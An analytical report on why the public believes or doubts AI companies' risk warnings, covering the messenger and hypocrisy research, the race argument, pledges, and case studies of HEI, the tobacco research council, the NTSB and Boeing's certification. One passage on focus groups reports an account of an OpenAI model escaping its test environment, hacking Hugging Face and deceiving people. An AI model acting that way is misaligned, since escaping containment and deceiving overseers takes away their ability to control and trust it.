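Few researchers have varied who delivers a message about AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive or negative text about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to a scientist or a news outlet, or to read nothing. Participants rated that effect from −100 to 100. The positive text raised the average rating by 20.4 points when attributed to a scientist and 20.7 when attributed to a news outlet. The negative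 text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The messenger made a difference to only one of the outcomes measured, how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it.

Messengers may still matter, because neither the scientist nor the news outlet had an obvious stake in the answer, so readers had little reason to discount one more than the other. A test of the suspicion would need to include a company among the speakers. Zhang (2026) describes such a test in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock social media post about an AI risk. The post came from one of six sources, including AI companies, scientists and governments, and participants rated how credible it was. Zhang has released the raw data, so other researchers can compare the companies' credibility with the scientists'. The result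 might not apply in the United States, where people trust AI much less.

The most suggestive American evidence comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August, in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script justified worry about catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these citations with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked Hugging Face and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

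The incident may have worked better because a listener doesn't need to trust a chief executive to believe in a break-in that others can investigate. However, Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random. In the new script, it also acknowledged that the risk sounded like science fiction and dropped a weak argument that AI makes people dumber, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing the executives.

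### Why people dislike hypocrites

Companies that warn about AI also build it, and people resent this not only because they doubt the warnings. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, a 2017 paper by Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand, reports five studies and proposes that people who condemn bad behaviour signal that they behave well themselves, and that others dislike hypocrites because this signal is false.

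*We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an online study in which 619 participants read about misconduct such as an athlete taking drugs or a student cheating in a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only if they knew nothing about how that character behaved. A further study found that condemning an act improved someone's reputation more than saying "I don't do it". In another, participants judged a character who illegally downloaded music more harshly if he had condemned downloading than if he had lied about it.

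The researchers then tested "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Confessing to an unrelated offence of equal seriousness didn't help.

When Amodei warns against reckless AI development, listeners may infer that Anthropic is careful. If they later conclude that it is racing like everyone else, they may feel more cheated than they would by a company that had said little about danger. This could be one reason Anthropic attracts so much of the hostility. But Amodei is open about building the technology he fears, so he resembles an honest hypocrite more than an ordinary one. By the same logic, his admission that AI companies had not delivered the benefits they promised wouldn't help him here, because it concerns a different failing.

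Evan Hubinger of Anthropic made a much more relevant admission in September 2026. According to Axios, he said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Judging by the reception of his post, his candour did him little good. One possible reason is that the 2017 studies measured how much people disliked hypocrites, not whether they believed them. Another is the size of the offence. An honest hypocrite is judged no more harshly than someone who commits the same offence silently, but both will be judged harshly if the offence is building something with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. Axios compared it to Boeing's head of safety announcing such odds for the next generation of aircraft.

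### The race argument

Axios reported that Amodei builds AI anyway because a less careful company would otherwise lead. The argument can be sound. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company leads and 10% if a careful one does. Suppose also that a careful company has an even chance of leading if it stays in the race, and that a careless one will lead if the careful company quits. By staying, the careful company cuts the risk from 20% to 15%.

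But another strong competitor also makes everyone hurry. If the extra haste adds three percentage points to the risk, the world is still safer with the careful company in the race, but if it adds seven, the company should have quit. The argument therefore depends on how much the company speeds up its rivals and how much more careful it really is than they are.

Outsiders don't see most of the safety work inside the companies, and nobody can observe how fast other companies would have gone if Anthropic had never existed. The people who run Anthropic have a financial interest in judging both favourably. Several companies can each believe they are the careful one, though they can't all be right, and a company that cared only about money would also claim to be careful.

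The race argument can't justify hiding an accident, however, because reporting one doesn't give a competitor the lead. It is also a weak reason to oppose a law that binds every competitor equally. OpenAI, Google and Meta could not have lost ground to one another under California's SB 1047, though they could have worried about developers beyond the state's reach. Companies that accept the race argument should especially want such laws, since a common rule would let them slow down together. By the autumn of 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk had all spoken in favour of slowing down or setting limits. That makes it harder for any of them to blame the others for the pace, although they can still point to China and antitrust law.

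### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is an act that only someone who means what they say would find worthwhile. Suppose a company would gain B in goodwill from pausing its training and lose c in revenue and time. A company that cares only about profit will pause if B is greater than c. A sincere one also places some value V on reducing the danger, so it will pause if B + V is greater than c. Pausing therefore shows sincerity only when c is between B and B + V.

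For example, if a pause costs $1 billion and brings $2 billion of goodwill from customers and regulators, both companies will pause and outsiders learn nothing. If it costs $5 billion and brings the same goodwill, only a company that values the added safety at more than $3 billion will pause. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 may have been expensive, but people outside the company don't know how much it cost or how much goodwill it brought. A suspicious person can assume a low cost and a large gain, and a trusting person can assume the opposite.

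Individual sacrifices are easier to measure, because others can estimate the value of the shares an employee gives up, but the public may not notice them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, resigned in May 2024 amid disputes over how much priority safety should have. Fortune (2026) pointed out that his departure and Geoffrey Hinton's from Google remained reference points for years but never caused a reaction like the one to Coxon's. A large sacrifice shows that the person making it isn't lying, but someone who already suspects a knowledge bias may take it as a sign of fanaticism.

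### Anthropic's dropped pledge and other broken promises

It is easier for a company to promise to stop under stated conditions than to stop when those conditions arrive. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. Outsiders could have used this commitment to check whether the company acted on its warnings. In February 2026, before any such pause had taken place, Anthropic dropped its commitments to unilateral pauses.

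One defence is the race argument, which holds that keeping the pledge could make the world less safe if a lone pause would only hand the lead to a careless competitor. Anthropic also changed its policy openly rather than ignoring it. But the company already knew about its competitors in 2023, when it accepted credit for promising to stop. People who thought better of Anthropic because of the pledge had a fair reason to revise that opinion.

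On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. The Center said more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Early signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

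The Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed. In 2026 it complained that Anthropic had failed to act on the danger, not that the danger was invented. Some of the others who signed the 2026 complaint were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. People who disagree completely about the risk can agree that a company's conduct doesn't match its words, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is.

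Anthropic's standing answer to the charge is the race argument. Twelve days after the statement appeared, Amodei published a request for a legal power to block training runs, which is consistent with that argument. Such a law would replace a promise that Anthropic could withdraw with a rule that it could not, but asking for it doesn't restore the pledge in the meantime.

Other technology companies had already made such promises look unreliable. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team co-led by Sutskever that would work on controlling superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team within a year. In February 2025 Google removed its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match the accounts of the two services. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it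 would link them, and the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information.

Someone who remembers these cases will reasonably assume that AI companies often make promises they won't keep. In the calculation above, this pushes a company's rate of empty statements towards 80%. The assumption may be unfair to some companies; Anthropic, for example, didn't mislead the European Commission. But most people know little about the differences between AI companies, so they have to judge a new promise by how earlier ones turned out.

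### Political cues

People who can't assess AI themselves may also follow politicians they trust. President Trump told his supporters in September 2026 that the danger was a hoax, while Bernie Sanders told his that AI development should stop. But opinion did not divide neatly by party. The Next Web reported that Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, responded to Coxon by promoting a bipartisan bill. David Sacks wanted Anthropic's share offering paused until someone could investigate Coxon's claims. A supporter of the president could have concluded that the warnings were false, frightening, or a reason to investigate Anthropic.

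The focus groups suggest that political identity affects how people receive a warning, but not through loyalty alone. Musk had worked for Trump, but his name didn't make the argument convincing to conservatives. They may have distrusted all three men as executives with something to sell, or found the danger implausible whoever described it. Wood's thesis cites a theory of social judgement in which a message far from the listener's own opinion does little or nothing to change it.

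*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that US adults rated AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, but that views of AI scientists were less politicised than views of climate scientists. The study used a national panel from 2023 to 2025. Trump's "hoax" posts came later and may have widened the gap between the parties.

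### When support and opposition both count as proof

Accusers have cited opposite conduct as evidence of the same motive. Sacks treats Anthropic's support for strict regulation as proof that it wants to capture the regulator. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that talk of extinction helped the industry obtain weak regulation. The article notes that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in September 2023, praised voluntary American rules seconds later, and pushed to water down the AI Act within months. It suggests that the chief executives more likely noticed how powerful the story was and used it than met in secret.

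Either account could be right, and a company may support a bad rule and oppose a good one for the same selfish reason. But a company must either support or oppose a given bill, so it is a mistake to count both responses as evidence that it is self-serving. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is purely self-serving. They expect a self-serving company to support a certain bill 70% of the time and a public-spirited one to support it 50% of the time. Their suspicion should rise to 58% if the company supports the bill and fall to about 38% if it opposes it.

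A suspicious person can avoid this mistake by reading the bill and saying beforehand what a selfish company would do. Someone who accepts Sacks's account might predict that Anthropic would oppose exemptions for small firms. Anthropic held out for one in SB 53, which should have made that person somewhat less suspicious. Someone who instead dismisses the exemption as a disguise, but would have called its absence a power grab, holds a belief that nothing Anthropic does could refute.

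Most suspicion is probably open to evidence. The 43% of Americans in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* who called company proposals self-serving may simply assume that AI companies, like banks and oil companies, look after themselves. People who discount a warning for this reason can still name something that would change their minds, such as an expensive pause confirmed by an outsider or a finding by someone the company doesn't pay.

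The companies' defenders can make the same mistake. If they treat a pause as proof that Anthropic is sincere, and continued training as proof that it is sincerely trying to stay ahead of careless rivals, then no decision about training could count against it. A company can avoid this by saying in advance what would make it stop and letting someone else judge whether that has happened.

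## When have people believed risk bodies close to industry?

Outsiders who judge a company's safety usually need its data, experts or money, and a suspicious public can hold any of these against them. This problem affects every technical risk body, meaning any organisation that assesses and reports on a hazard most people can't assess for themselves. The usual remedy is structural independence, which means keeping the body's funding, appointments and publication separate from those whose work it judges.

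Two American bodies that work closely with industry, the Health Effects Institute and the National Transportation Safety Board, have kept much of their credibility for decades. The tobacco industry's research council lost all of its credibility, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost a great deal after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Useful points of comparison are who paid for each body, who made its appointments, who chose its questions and who could stop publication. The best sign that people believed a body is that those who disliked a finding accepted it anyway.

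### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) began with a dispute over vehicle exhaust. In 1977 Congress required vehicle companies to test whether their emissions harmed health. The companies got on badly with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and HEI's longtime president, Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, called the result "dueling, defensive science". Henry Schacht, who ran the engine maker Cummins, proposed an independent agency that government and industry would fund equally. *Science (and Engineering!) in Action* (Wall, 2023) reports his view that "Facts are friendly!" Schacht also wanted evidence that the regulator wouldn't later reject, because engine makers plan years ahead. HEI opened in 1980 under Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered his officials to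 fire.

Greenbaum (2012) told Congress in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* that the EPA administrator and the industry must both agree to the directors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), none of whom may currently work for a sponsor, so either side can block a director it thinks is biased. The directors then appoint two expert committees without asking the sponsors. One committee chooses studies by open competition, and the other, which has had no part in the research, writes a critical commentary on each result. Sponsors can suggest priorities for HEI's five-year plans, but they don't select or review studies, and HEI publishes every result. HEI takes no positions on policy because its directors worried that, if it did, people would read later findings as support for a position it had already taken.

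### The reanalysis of 2000

HEI's hardest test concerned two studies of fine particles, which are bits of soot and other pollution less than 2.5 micrometres across. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A study using American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults found death rates 17% higher in the most polluted cities than in the least polluted. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these results to set its first limits on fine particles. *Prevailing winds* (Harvard School of Public Health, 2012) reports that the agency put the cost of the limits at $6 billion to $8 billion, while industry spokesmen put it at hundreds of billions.

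Opponents demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality. An industry-backed group sent protesters in white lab coats to Capitol Hill with signs that read "Harvard, release the data!" A spokesman for the National Association of Manufacturers asked what the researchers were hiding. James Ware, then the school's acting dean, later admitted to another motive. He expected "endless aggravation" from hostile people searching the data for anything to attack.

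In April 1997 Ware asked HEI to reanalyse the study, and the American Cancer Society later asked HEI to include its study too. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) says that HEI's directors appointed nine experts to oversee the work and excluded anyone who had been involved in either study. The directors judged people who had taken a public position on the EPA's limits case by case, considering what each had said and how. In June the experts held a workshop for 75 people, including the original researchers and their critics, to decide what to test.

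Thirteen teams applied to do the analysis. The experts checked the best applicants for three conflicts of interest: research meant to support a position on the limits, close ties to the original researchers, and involvement in writing the EPA's review of the science. They chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team submitted its plan for public comment in April 1998, which made it harder to choose methods later to get a convenient answer. The original researchers supplied data and explanations but did none of the reanalysis. They could publish comments on the results. A separate panel reviewed the work.

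Krewski's team first audited a sample of the records and repeated the calculations. The audit found a few errors, such as two mismatched dates of death among 250 records, but they made no material difference. For the Six Cities Study, the team estimated the risk of death in the dirtiest city at 1.28 times that in the cleanest, compared with the original estimate of 1.26. For the Cancer Society study, its estimate was 1.18, compared with the original 1.17.

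The team then looked for other explanations for the link between fine particles and death. The link changed little when they accounted for facts about individuals, such as exercise and marital status, or for most facts about their cities, including income and water hardness. But it weakened when they accounted for population change, sulphur dioxide (another pollutant) or similarities between neighbouring cities. It was stronger among people who had not finished high school. Krewski's team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible, and HEI's reviewers warned that no single study of this kind can establish a cause.

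### How each side took it

In April 2000, three months before HEI released the full report with its qualifications, the American Lung Association announced that the research "vindicates EPA" and should silence the critics, according to Truckinginfo's *New Diesel Research Said to Vindicate EPA*. Glenn Keller, who headed the engine makers' trade association, had not seen this particular study. He wouldn't go as far as the Lung Association, but he said that "certainly there is some connection" and asked whether particles did little harm below some level.

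Steven Milloy, a commentator who campaigned against what he called junk science, rejected the report in Fox News' *The EPA's Secret Science*. He had run a group that a public relations firm set up for Philip Morris. But he didn't dispute that HEI had reproduced the original results, and called this "hardly a surprise" because it had used nearly the same methods. The argument was now about what Harvard's numbers meant. Milloy objected that nobody had measured any individual's exposure, that the data on exercise and health were poor, and that a correlation of this size could have another cause.

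This may be the best evidence that HEI changed opponents' minds about anything, and it is limited. Lester Grant, a senior EPA scientist, thought the studies went "a long way towards laying to rest" the controversy, as California Healthline's *EPA Study Review Links Soot to Early Deaths* reported, but his agency had won the argument. The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the limits in February 2001, but the case was about the constitution and whether the EPA had to consider costs, according to DieselNet's *EPA ozone and PM2.5 standards upheld by the US Supreme Court* (2001). The ruling therefore doesn't show that the truckers who had sued believed the science.

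Some opponents remained unconvinced. In *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality*, published by a free-market think tank, Arnett (2010) still called the association weak and said the limits had not improved health. John Graham, a former Harvard professor who had overseen regulation in George W. Bush's White House, approved of the handover to HEI but complained in 2012 that the public still couldn't see the data. In January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that would have given less weight to studies with confidential data, but a federal court threw it out within weeks. Having a trusted intermediary check data that must stay private can't satisfy people who want to check the data themselves.

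### HEI's money and its critics

When HEI published the reanalysis, it typically got half its money from the EPA and half from 28 makers of vehicles and engines. The average company supplied under 2% of the budget, so no single company could do much damage by leaving, but the EPA could do a great deal.

The balance has since shifted. According to Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), EPA grants for air pollution research fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributed about $5.3 million in both years. If all the industry money went to the same programme, industry's share of the combined funding rose from 55% to 70%. The EPA was still the largest sponsor overall because it also paid $5.1 million for energy research, mainly on oil and gas. HEI as a whole spent $2.5 million more than it received.

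In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, which collects federal award data. That averages $3 million a year, more than in the year before but well below industry's contribution. The money came from the Office of Air and Radiation, which drafts the pollution limits. The EPA has shut down its research office, as Environmental Health News' *Trump administration's elimination of EPA’s research office weakens chemical risk oversight* reported. HEI's rules on appointments and publication don't depend on equal funding, but its defenders could no longer tell a critic that EPA and industry money balance each other.

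Some of HEI's own sponsors have criticized it, and so have people who think it too kind to them. A 1993 review quoted by Wall criticized its "lack of relevance and timeliness" and its poor relations with sponsors. The reanalysis took three years, and the EPA had issued its limits before Krewski's team began work. A body that insists on competitions, public plans and outside review will often finish too late to inform the decision that prompted the question.

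The more serious criticism concerns diesel. In 2012 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer. HEI was meanwhile managing studies funded jointly by government and industry, which found that exhaust from newer, cleaner engines did not cause cancer in laboratory animals. *State-Variable and Representativeness Errors Conceal “Clean Diesel” Harm* (Shrader-Frechette, 2015) accused the studies of bias, unrepresentative evidence and conflicts of interest. AIHA's *The Little Engine That Could*, an article in an industrial hygiene magazine, said HEI had "overhyped" the results.

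New engines emit far fewer particles, so the finding is plausible. But older trucks stay on the road for decades, and a company can benefit when researchers honestly answer a question that suits it. HEI's safeguards are weaker on the choice of questions than on publication, because sponsors help set its priorities. Attacks from both directions don't prove that HEI is fair, since it could have been wrong about both soot and diesel.

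### The tobacco industry's research council

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met in New York to discuss new evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. They hired John Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, he persuaded them to fund science rather than shun it, and to use it to create doubt. A few weeks later the companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, in which they promised to put people's health above every other business consideration. In 1964 the committee became the Council for Tobacco Research.

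On paper the council resembled HEI. A board of scientists from universities and hospitals chose which research to fund. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* quotes the council's promise to grantees of "complete scientific freedom". Its first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a respected geneticist who had once led the country's main cancer charity. The council gave out roughly $300 million over four decades, and much of the research it funded was sound. The companies' lawyers later pointed out that reports by the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, had cited some of it.

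The companies got what they wanted through the choice of research topics, without needing to falsify results. Many grants went to basic research on how cancer develops, or on heredity, which was unlikely to reveal much about cigarettes. Each grant allowed the industry to claim that it was investigating and that the question was still open. In 1954, before the grants could have produced anything, the committee sent more than 170,000 doctors a booklet of quotations from scientists who doubted the link with cancer. For years, Little kept telling reporters that nobody had proved the link.

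The council also paid for "special projects" that bypassed the scientific board. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a JAMA study of internal documents, examined how industry lawyers helped select research. In a later lawsuit against the companies, the Department of Justice (2003) argued that lawyers had recommended which special projects to approve and that the companies had followed their advice. It listed these projects under the same heading as the preparation of witnesses. A researcher whose work would help in court could therefore get money without competing on scientific merit.

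Scientists funded by the council also could not always publish freely. In the 1970s Freddy Homburger exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke under a contract with the council and found growths in their throats that he considered cancerous. He later said the council's representatives had pressed him to drop the word "cancer" and warned him that he would never get another penny if he refused. He published in milder terms, and the council stopped funding him.

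Industry documents then ended whatever belief remained. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed thousands of pages from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco, and lawsuits made millions more public. In a 1978 memo, a Philip Morris executive recalled that the industry had set up the committee as a "shield". A settlement with the states dissolved the council in 1998. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had conspired to deceive the public and barred them from re-creating the council, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes.

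The council never won over its opponents, and in 1964, ten years into its work, the Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. But the council could serve the companies as long as smokers and juries thought the experts disagreed, even if it changed no expert's mind. It was useful in this way for a long time, partly because it gave grants to honest scientists.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

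Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 to find out why transport accidents happen. The board could reach its own conclusions, but it was administratively part of the Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When the board investigated a plane crash, it might have to examine whether the FAA had approved a bad design or failed to enforce a rule, and if so, blame another part of its own department.

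In 1972 a cargo door blew off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 over Ontario, but the pilots managed to land. The board recommended that the FAA require a better lock. The FAA's head instead let the manufacturer ask airlines to make changes voluntarily. In March 1974 the same kind of door came off another DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. Later that year Congress passed a law taking the board out of the department. Congress wrote in the law that investigators might have to criticise any agency, and so must be "totally separate and independent from any other department, bureau, commission, or agency".

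Taxpayers now fund the board directly through Congress. The president nominates its five members for fixed terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party.

The board has only a few hundred staff and can't know every aircraft as well as its maker does. It therefore invites companies and unions to join an investigation as "parties", while the FAA takes part by right. Their experts work in groups led by the board's investigators, examining things like the engines or the flight recorders. Boeing's engineers may work alongside the pilots' union and the airline, and each has a reason to notice if another leaves something out. The board does not admit lawyers, insurers or people who are suing.

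Once the facts have been gathered, the board's staff write the analysis without the parties, and its members vote on the probable cause at a public meeting. The parties can submit their own conclusions, which the board puts on the public record. The board can punish a party that publicises its own version early. It removed Tesla from a crash investigation in 2018 for releasing information, and in 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative material after the company briefed reporters about a door panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX.

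The crash of USAir Flight 427, which killed 132 people near Pittsburgh in 1994, tested these rules. Boeing, which had built the plane, a 737, was a party to the investigation. Its engineers supplied much of the knowledge the board relied on, but the company maintained that the evidence pointed more to the pilots than to the aircraft. After more than four years, the board instead concluded that a jammed valve had probably moved the rudder opposite to the direction the pilots wanted. Boeing redesigned the rudder controls, and in 2002 the FAA ordered airlines to install the new version.

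The board can't order anyone to do anything. If it wrote the rules, it would have to investigate accidents that its own rules had failed to prevent, and it would be in the FAA's position. It also doesn't have to weigh a recommendation's cost against its benefits, as a regulator must. But regulators can delay or refuse what it recommends. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, killing 230 people, the board recommended keeping flammable vapour out of tanks, and the FAA didn't require it until 2008.

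The Department of Transportation must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days, so a refusal is at least public. The board has long reported that recipients adopt about four in five of its recommendations. That rate is better evidence of belief than praise from people who already agreed, though a board could raise its rate by avoiding expensive recommendations.

In 2000, RAND researchers hired by the board to study its methods warned that a manufacturer facing huge lawsuits has a motive to steer an investigation. They advised the board to rely more on independent experts from universities and government laboratories. Bereaved families can't be parties to an investigation, and they may learn that the aircraft's maker helped examine the wreckage. Some people still believe a missile destroyed Flight 800, despite four years of investigation. The board members' independence isn't guaranteed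 either. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, who then sued. The law allows a president to remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has let company engineers approve parts of their employers' aircraft for decades. For much of that time, it chose these engineers individually and they reported to it. Under a system the FAA introduced in 2005 and extended to Boeing in 2009, the company selected and managed them. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to act for the agency, and an FAA office of just over 40 people supervised them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that each part of the aircraft met the rules.

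The MAX's large engines were mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software known as MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased the amount the software could move the stabiliser on the tail at once from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Many of the FAA engineers certifying the aircraft did not know about the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the officials who set the training requirements.

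A faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. The FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way. The two accidents killed 346 people.

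In 2016, before either crash, Boeing surveyed its employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A House committee that obtained the survey also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, for example over how well to protect the rudder cables. The FAA could not have solved that problem just by taking the work back from Boeing.

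Foreign regulators had largely accepted the FAA's judgement of American aircraft. After the second crash, China, the European Union and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did. European officials then insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. These regulators understood certification and had relied on the FAA by choice, so their change of mind is strong evidence that they had lost trust in it.

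There is a serious case for delegation. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. American airlines had become extremely safe while the agency delegated heavily, and an expert committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound in principle. Another review, by regulators from several countries under a former NTSB chairman, found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it properly. Both conclusions can be true, because a regulator can safely delegate a task if it understands the task well enough to notice when it is done badly. In late 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more say over who does the work and made it illegal for managers to interfere with those people.

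### What the believed bodies had in common

| | HEI | Tobacco council | NTSB | Boeing's certification staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | The EPA and vehicle makers | Cigarette companies | Taxpayers | Boeing |
| Who appointed? | Directors acceptable to both sponsors | Cigarette companies | President and Senate | Boeing, under FAA rules |
| Who chose the questions? | Expert committee, with advice from sponsors | Scientific board, with lawyers choosing some projects | The board, within duties set by law | The FAA, relying on what Boeing told it |
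| Who could stop publication? | No sponsor | The council, for some contracts | No party | Boeing and the FAA, since most files were confidential |
| Did opponents accept the findings? | In part | No | Often | Foreign regulators did until 2019 |

Industry money alone doesn't explain which bodies people believed. Vehicle makers supplied half of HEI's budget in its best years, while the FAA, a public agency, failed to supervise a private company. Whether one interest provides all the funding matters more. A cigarette company's executives could agree among themselves what their council was for, but vehicle makers could not do that at HEI without the EPA noticing.

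Both of the bodies that people believed also gave people with opposing interests a role before anyone knew the answer, though neither let them write the conclusions. Critics of the Harvard study helped decide what HEI should test, and a pilots' union can watch Boeing's engineers handle a broken valve. Involving opponents this early makes it harder to call the method rigged later. The tobacco council had no adversary inside it. The FAA was supposed to play that role in certifying the MAX, but it lacked the staff and the information.

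The tobacco council's eminent scientists protected nobody, because they controlled only part of its budget and none of its publicity. A risk body doesn't have to stay out of policy to be believed. People have trusted both HEI, which avoids recommendations, and the NTSB, whose job is to make them, though neither can impose a rule.

Four cases can't show which of these features is necessary. Five features, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and four bodies can illustrate at most four of them. These bodies are also famous because of how they turned out, and a less famous one may have had every safeguard and still been ignored. Part of the NTSB's credibility may also come from having easier questions to answer. It investigates accidents that have already happened and usually has wreckage to examine, whereas HEI has to estimate small effects across large populations, and AI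 evaluators may have to judge a danger that has never occurred.

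## What have openness and public participation achieved?

An organisation that has lost people's trust usually promises to publish more and to listen more. If it publishes its data and its critics' comments, outsiders can look for mistakes, but if it publishes only its conclusions, readers have to take them on trust. Officials at a public hearing can listen and then do what they had already planned, unless the people attending have the power to refuse the plan. Climate scientists, geneticists, British food officials and nuclear waste companies have all tried some form of openness or participation, with mixed results.

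### How a false date got into a climate report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments have since used as a model for panels on AI, does no research of its own. More than a thousand volunteer scientists assess what others have published, and representatives of 194 governments approve the summaries line by line. In a 938-page volume of its 2007 report, the IPCC wrote that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. It cited a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken the date from a magazine article. Glaciologists expected the largest glaciers to last far longer.

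In November 2009 the glaciologist Vijay Kumar Raina questioned claims that Himalayan glaciers were melting rapidly, in a paper for the Indian government. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Newspapers soon reported that the IPCC's date for the glaciers' disappearance, 2035, had no scientific basis. The timing was bad for the IPCC, because someone had just released more than 1,000 stolen emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Critics said the emails showed a conspiracy to manipulate data, but several investigations rejected that accusation.

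On 20 January 2010 the IPCC's leaders expressed regret over "poorly substantiated estimates" of how fast the glaciers were melting. The InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, later criticised the statement for coming more than a month after the mistake was widely known and for not making clear whether there was an error or whether the IPCC would correct it.

Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General had asked the InterAcademy Council to review how the IPCC worked. The council's committee of 12, led by a former president of Princeton, took evidence from more than 400 people. *Climate change assessments* (InterAcademy Council, 2010) judged the IPCC's process successful overall, but also traced how the 2035 date for the glaciers' disappearance had got through it. Six experts had reviewed the first draft of the section without objecting. On the second draft, David Saltz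 of Ben Gurion University noticed that one sentence had the glaciers vanishing by 2035 and the next had them shrinking to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The section's authors noted that they had "missed to clarify this one" and left the text unchanged. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University cited research suggesting that some large glaciers in the region were growing, and the authors replied that they hadn't been able to get hold of it.

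The committee could reconstruct all this because the IPCC had kept the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies and put them online. This openness let outsiders find out exactly how the mistake happened, though it didn't prevent it. Openness also produced more material than anyone could handle well. Drafts of the whole 2007 assessment drew 90,000 comments, and authors on a tight schedule had to record an answer to each. The committee recommended that editors pick out the most important criticisms and make sure the authors dealt with them.

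### The IPCC's new rules

In 2011 the IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting mistakes. Anyone can report one by email, according to the IPCC's *Error Protocol*. Under the detailed rules the IPCC agreed that May, if a chapter's authors deny the mistake, a small review group examines the claim. If the dispute continues, it goes to at least three experts who had no part in the chapter. If they cannot resolve it, the IPCC publishes a "contested erratum" to tell readers about the disagreement.

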